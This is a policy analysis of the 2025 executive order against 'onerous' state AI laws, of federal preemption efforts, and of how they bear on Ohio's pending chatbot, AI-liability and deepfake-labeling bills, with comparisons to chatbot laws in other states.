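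Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The order doesn't define "onerous", but the list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The first category is mainly aimed at laws against discrimination by AI. The order singles out Colorado's, which it claims could make models produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

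Under Section 5, states with laws on the list would lose some of their funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. They would lose only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. The federal government allotted Ohio about $794 million from the program in 2023, so the leftover amount could be large.

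Federal agencies must also consider adding AI conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one. A state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. If Ohio passed House Bill 524 and then accepted a three-year grant on these terms, its attorney general could not sue chatbot companies for three years. But the bill allows six years to sue, so the attorney general could still bring many of those cases afterwards.

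Courts may strike down these conditions because Congress controls federal spending, and an agency generally can't attach a condition that Congress hasn't authorized. The order partly reflects this limit, since it withholds broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The order also assigns tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but the time limit for doing so starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

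The exception for child safety applies only to the recommendation that section 8 tells two White House advisers to draft for Congress. The advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. Section 8 does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) was therefore too broad when it described child safety as exempt from federal preemption efforts generally.

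The White House has made a wider promise not to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, published in June 2026. This is some comfort to the sponsors of Ohio's bills, but the administration could drop the promise without amending the order.

### What could cancel an Ohio law

An executive order can't cancel a state law, because the president can't make federal law alone. Congress could override state law because the Constitution makes valid federal statutes superior to state ones, and its Commerce Clause gives Congress broad power over products sold nationwide, such as ChatGPT. Congress could expressly forbid states to penalize chatbot companies for what their products tell users. Even without such a ban, a federal law would override an Ohio law if a company couldn't obey both.

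In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass a law. It has to regulate private parties or give them a right to operate free of state rules. A carefully written federal moratorium on state AI laws could probably do this by protecting AI companies directly.

A court could also strike down an Ohio law under the Commerce Clause without any new federal statute, but the Supreme Court's ruling on California's pork rules would make such a case hard for the task force to win. The greater danger to House Bill 524 is a free-speech challenge, which AI companies could bring themselves.

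Federal agencies have less power here than the order implies. A regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency authority to issue it. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which asserts that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no such authority. EPIC is an advocacy group, but it has the better argument, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads a law, and judges don't have to agree with that reading.

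### From the order to December 2026

The administration missed or delayed much of what the order required. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but Broadband Breakfast mentions no published list in its November account of the year's main federal moves.

The guidance on broadband money was due the same day. On 6 March the agency in charge postponed it, leaving states unsure how they could spend $21 billion and which of them might lose their share (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the guidance within two months. On 11 June members of Congress complained in a letter (2026) that states still lacked it, and it had not appeared by late June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026). For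 at least the first half of 2026, an Ohio legislator could not know whether voting for a given bill would cost the state money. That uncertainty could make a cautious legislator wait, but it is a weaker threat than a letter that names a law and a sum.

The main court test of a state AI law was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The act sought to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it before any judge ruled, and Gov. Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements.

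AP reported in June that the White House had not indicated that it had gone to court against any state AI law. This conflicts with the account of the Colorado case, unless the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit rather than filing its own. Either way, the case set no precedent that Ohio would have to follow. It also doesn't prove that federal lawsuits make states retreat, because Polis himself had been pressing legislators to soften the act.

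Several attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium, and that Republicans tried again that December without success. In its framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for one national standard, along with protections for children and for people who pay electricity bills near data centers. The framework has no legal force.

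A draft bill followed in June from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that these were laws on AI development. House Bill 524 would ban both developing and deploying a harmful model, so the draft could have suspended the ban on development and left the ban on deployment in place.

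The two representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state laws that protect minors, laws that apply to businesses generally, and rules for companies that deploy AI made by others. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the US House in January 2027, so her version may have better prospects than the June draft.

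None of this was close to passing in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the US House floor. In the Senate, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, was asked about AI legislation that month. He listed Congress's other unfinished work and replied, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*).

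Federal bills on children's safety could affect House Bill 524 more directly. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in May 2026, would require age checks and bar companies from offering chatbots to children, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner (2026). The firm also describes a dispute over whether another bill, the KIDS Act, should override state child-protection laws. The exception in Trump's order would not settle that dispute, because Congress doesn't have to follow the White House's recommendations.

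### Which Ohio bills look exposed

House Bill 524 is not an obvious target of the order. It doesn't require companies to disclose anything, and encouraging someone to commit suicide is hard to describe as a "truthful output". The child-safety exception covers the bill only partly, because the bill also protects adults. In December 2025 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought it unclear whether the Commerce Department's list would include even California's chatbot law, which had already been enacted. Ohio's sponsors could put the protections for minors in a separate section, which would make them easier to defend while keeping the protections for adults.

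House Bill 469 is harder to classify. Denying personhood to software costs AI companies almost nothing, and several Republican-led states have done it. But a company would call the bill's liability provisions burdensome because they make an owner pay for harm that nobody could have prevented, although the order doesn't mention liability. The bill's duty to notify authorities after a serious accident could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act's limits on state incident reporting, at least for developers.

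Senate Bill 163 looks the most exposed, even though it has advanced furthest. Its labeling rules would force companies to include information in every AI-generated image and video. ZwillGen considered transparency requirements a likely target for the list. Ohio could cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to include factual information in his advertisements. A label that identifies an image as AI-generated is also factual, but most images are not advertisements, so the precedent may not cover them.

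| Bill | Provision most at risk | Provision least at risk |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 524 | Penalties for encouraging adults to harm themselves | Penalties for encouraging minors to do so |
| House Bill 469 | Liability without fault; accident notices | Ban on AI personhood |
| Senate Bill 163 | Watermarks and provenance data | Ban on AI-generated child abuse images |

Combining watermark rules with a ban on abuse images in Senate Bill 163 is less risky than it appears. Under Ohio's general rules on statutes, the valid parts of a law survive if a court strikes down another part, so a ruling against the watermark rules should leave the ban in force. The federal funding conditions pose a broader risk because they apply to the whole state. Legislators could avoid them by passing the criminal provisions without the watermark rules, which need more drafting anyway.

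### How Ohio lawmakers responded

Claggett opposed federal limits on state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In November 2025 he, Cockley and other Ohio legislators signed a letter to Congress from 280 state lawmakers opposing a proposed ban on such laws. The other Ohio signatories included Republican Reps. Rodney Creech, Johnathan Newman and David Thomas and Republican Sen. Jane Timken. Claggett told State Affairs, in an article posted by the Ohio House of Representatives, that he agreed with Trump about having one national system for "some of the stuff" but would not stand by while criminals used AI against Ohioans.

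He had been blunter about Congress in October, saying "we're not going to sit here and take the abuses" (Miller, 2025, *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*). In November he predicted that many of the AI bills in his committee would eventually get out, but of the main ones, only House Bill 392 did. By April he had shifted to treating Congress's speed as relevant to Ohio's schedule, though he didn't propose stopping work.

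On 17 December 2025 Cockley filed House Concurrent Resolution 31, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley Files Resolution Opposing Trump Administration Overreach on AI Regulation* (2025). Sen. Louis Blessing III, a Republican, introduced a companion resolution in the Senate. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 31* would condemn a moratorium on state AI laws "in all of its iterations" and urge Congress to keep one out of any legislation. Both chambers would have to adopt the resolution, but it would not need the governor's signature.

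The resolution relies on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government, and argues that Congress has no explicit power over AI. This argument is weak, because the Constitution doesn't mention aircraft or medicines either, and Congress regulates both through its power over commerce. The resolution's objection to executive orders that try to legislate is stronger, though Trump's order mostly directs his own officials, which presidents may do. The resolution's best argument is a practical one, that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress.

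Cockley's resolution was assigned to Claggett's committee, which had not reported it by late August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Concurrent Resolution 31*. Blessing's version was also still in committee in February, according to the House's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 14*. Disagreement with the main point of Cockley's resolution is an unlikely reason for the delay, because Claggett had signed a letter with much the same message. A Republican might prefer not to hold a recorded vote against Trump, or might see little use in a resolution without legal force.

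Other Republicans were less willing to confront the White House. John Fortney, a spokesman for the Senate's Republican majority, told WDTN that Blessing's resolution reflected "his own personal opinion" and not necessarily the caucus's view (*Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution*, 2025). Blessing had said that legislators were "elected, not hired" and asked how they could go home and tell voters to wait for Congress.

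Justin Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce took a middle position in the same report. He wanted a minimally burdensome national standard rather than a patchwork of state laws, but thought states could justifiably protect their citizens in the meantime. This fits the Chamber's support for House Bills 392 and 628, neither of which would directly require much of AI companies.

Huffman's comments in April suggest that federal pressure is a poor excuse for delaying every bill. Despite his legal doubts about state AI regulation, he told reporters that law enforcement and the protection of minors would remain local matters. State Affairs quoted him as saying that Ohio would "need to continue to put those protections in place". House Bill 786, on AI-generated child abuse images, would be such a protection, but it has not left committee. House Minority Leader Dani Isaacsohn praised states for trying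 to be "the adults in the room" while Congress did nothing.

### Florida, Utah and the states that went ahead

Federal pressure affected AI legislation in at least two Republican-led states. In Florida, Gov. Ron DeSantis wanted parents to have control over children's companion chatbots and companies to tell customers when they were talking to AI. House Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave AI to the federal government, and the House refused to advance the legislation. A chatbot bill that required parental consent sat in a House committee for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

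The White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on California and New York laws, AP reported. Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia's bill to make AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans then failed when the session ended on 6 March. Bloomberg Government reported that no bills regulating AI had passed, but AP counts Utah among the states that now require developers to embed provenance data in digital content, so the state may still be regulating AI to some extent.

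Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed leaders who "occupy a choke point" in state politics and give in to intimidation. The description suits Florida's speaker, who openly deferred to Washington. It could also suit Huffman and Claggett in Ohio, who can stop a bill that most members might support. But nobody has published a White House memo to Ohio legislators, and neither man has said that the administration asked him to hold back.

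Indiana, a Republican state, still passed a narrow AI rule. Gov. Mike Braun signed a bill that forbids using automated systems to process health-care claims without human review. Ohio's House Bill 579 also deals with AI in health insurance.

Texas is a limited comparison for Ohio here because it enacted House Bill 149 in 2025, months before Trump's order. The law requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, restricts the collection of biometric data, and targets AI-generated sexual material involving children. Its sponsor, Republican Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government he wasn't particularly worried about the order. He said Texas had regulated things it "absolutely" did not want AI to do, rather than what AI could theoretically do.

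Three Republican-led states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, passed chatbot laws in 2026 after the federal order, according to AP. Tennessee also enacted its ban on AI personhood that April. Since the order did not stop these states from passing AI laws, it probably does not alone explain why Ohio's bills stalled.

| State | Outcome | Connection to federal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | House blocked chatbot legislation in 2026 | Speaker wanted federal rules instead |
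| Utah | AI safety-plan bill failed in 2026 | White House sent a memo against a bill |
| Indiana | Required human review of health claims | Went ahead with a narrow rule |
| Texas | Passed a broader AI law in 2025 | Acted before the order |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Passed chatbot laws in 2026 | Went ahead after the order |
| Ohio | Most AI bills still in committee | Chairman said Congress's pace mattered |

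Ohio's record is also mixed. The Senate passed Senate Bill 163 unanimously five months after the order, although the bill contains the labeling rules most likely to annoy the administration. House Bill 185, the deepfake bill, had already been before Claggett's committee for more than six months when Trump signed the order. Federal pressure may have slowed Ohio's legislators, but they were already moving slowly before the order.

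The comparison can't show what would have happened to House Bill 524 without the order. Cockley and Mathews introduced the bill in October 2025, less than two months before Trump signed the order, so there is almost no earlier period to compare. The other states' bills were different, and a legislature that passes a mild disclosure rule might reject a $50,000 penalty. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so a well-timed memo can stop a bill there, while Ohio legislators had most of 2026 to recover from one. The comparison also misses any pressure applied by telephone, which leaves no public record.

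Most AI bills fail even without a threat from Washington. In 2025, legislators in 42 states introduced more than 210 bills on the private development and use of AI. Fewer than 10% (about 20) became law, including five on chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures reported by Miller.

Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the same organization. In the first weeks of the year, they filed 78 bills related to chatbots in 27 states (Baker Botts, 2026, *AI Chatbot Regulation*). Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* later reported bills to restrict minors' access in at least 29 states. The total had reached nearly 100 chatbot bills by August, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). AP's June report named six states that had passed chatbot laws that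 year: Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon. AP gave these as examples, so the true number may be higher. Even if three times as many states had passed laws, most chatbot bills would still have failed or been pending, so Ohio's result is ordinary.

### Duties in other states' chatbot laws

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user every three hours that it is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

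Connecticut's 2026 law is stricter about access. According to AP, it bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless their makers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and given parents tools to manage their child's use.

If a 15-year-old in Columbus spent four hours on a companion app and mentioned wanting to die, California law would require the app to remind the teenager that it was software and offer a crisis line. Connecticut law would require the company to have built in safeguards and parental controls beforehand. Ohio's House Bill 524 would require none of this. The company could face a penalty of up to $50,000 if the chatbot encouraged self-harm, but not if it changed the subject or failed to help.

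This makes the Ohio bill simpler and would let companies choose how to prevent harm, but it gives a company that wants to obey the law no list of steps to follow. A short duty to refer users in crisis to the 988 line would address failures that keep appearing in tests of chatbots, and the attorney general could prove a breach of that duty much more easily than encouragement.

House Bill 524 has an advantage over laws that depend on a user's age: it would protect all users, so a company wouldn't need to check anyone's age to comply. The Pennsylvania House voted 133–70 in September 2026 for a chatbot bill with fines of up to $100,000 a day per violation, with 30 Republicans joining every Democrat in support. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reported Republican Rep. Jason Ortitay's objection that companies would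 have to collect more information about everyone to find out who was a child. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes a similar complaint about age verification.

ITIF also criticizes chatbot bills for vague definitions of harm, and that criticism applies to House Bill 524. Texas's House Bill 149 is a better model. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, other physical self-harm, harm to others or crime. The state's attorney general enforces the ban and must normally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. The intent requirement makes the law easier to defend on free-speech grounds, but the law would rarely apply to a company whose chatbot encouraged suicide by accident. A recklessness standard would be a compromise.

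Utah's House Bill 452 of 2025 requires suppliers of mental-health chatbots to disclose certain information and limits advertising during conversations. A company that adopts a detailed safety policy gets a defense in court. This resembles what Ohio's House Bill 628 would offer, but Utah limits the defense to one kind of product and also imposes legal duties.

### Who drafts the chatbot bills

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had heavy input into many state chatbot bills. Some became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most popular chatbots from the rules the laws appear to create. Legislators in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington introduced bills based largely on California's law, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

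Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six similar state bills and found that Google had intervened on at least three. Small differences in wording can decide whom such bills protect. Arizona's rules for children would apply only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child who used a free chatbot without an account might get no protection. Hawaii's would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Companies can fairly argue for some such limit, since they can't follow special rules for children they can't identify, but a strict knowledge test also gives them a reason to avoid learning which users are minors.

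Ohio is not among the states that NPR or Transformer connects with Google's drafting. Industry is also unlikely to have written House Bill 524, because the bill has no knowledge requirement, no exemption for general-purpose chatbots and no minimum company size, all of which a lawyer for Google would have wanted. Google asks for a federal law with "pause-and-direct" protocols for conversations about self-harm and disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient. House Bill 524 contains neither. Private lobbying to delay the bill is still possible.

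Advocacy groups, like companies, offer legislators ready-made text. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wrote a "People-First Chatbot Bill" and shared it with lawmakers in several states, according to EPIC's *Privacy Daily* (2025). Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* offers another model bill and help with passing it. Borrowed text is often better drafted than what two busy legislators can write themselves, and House Bill 524 would have benefited from some.
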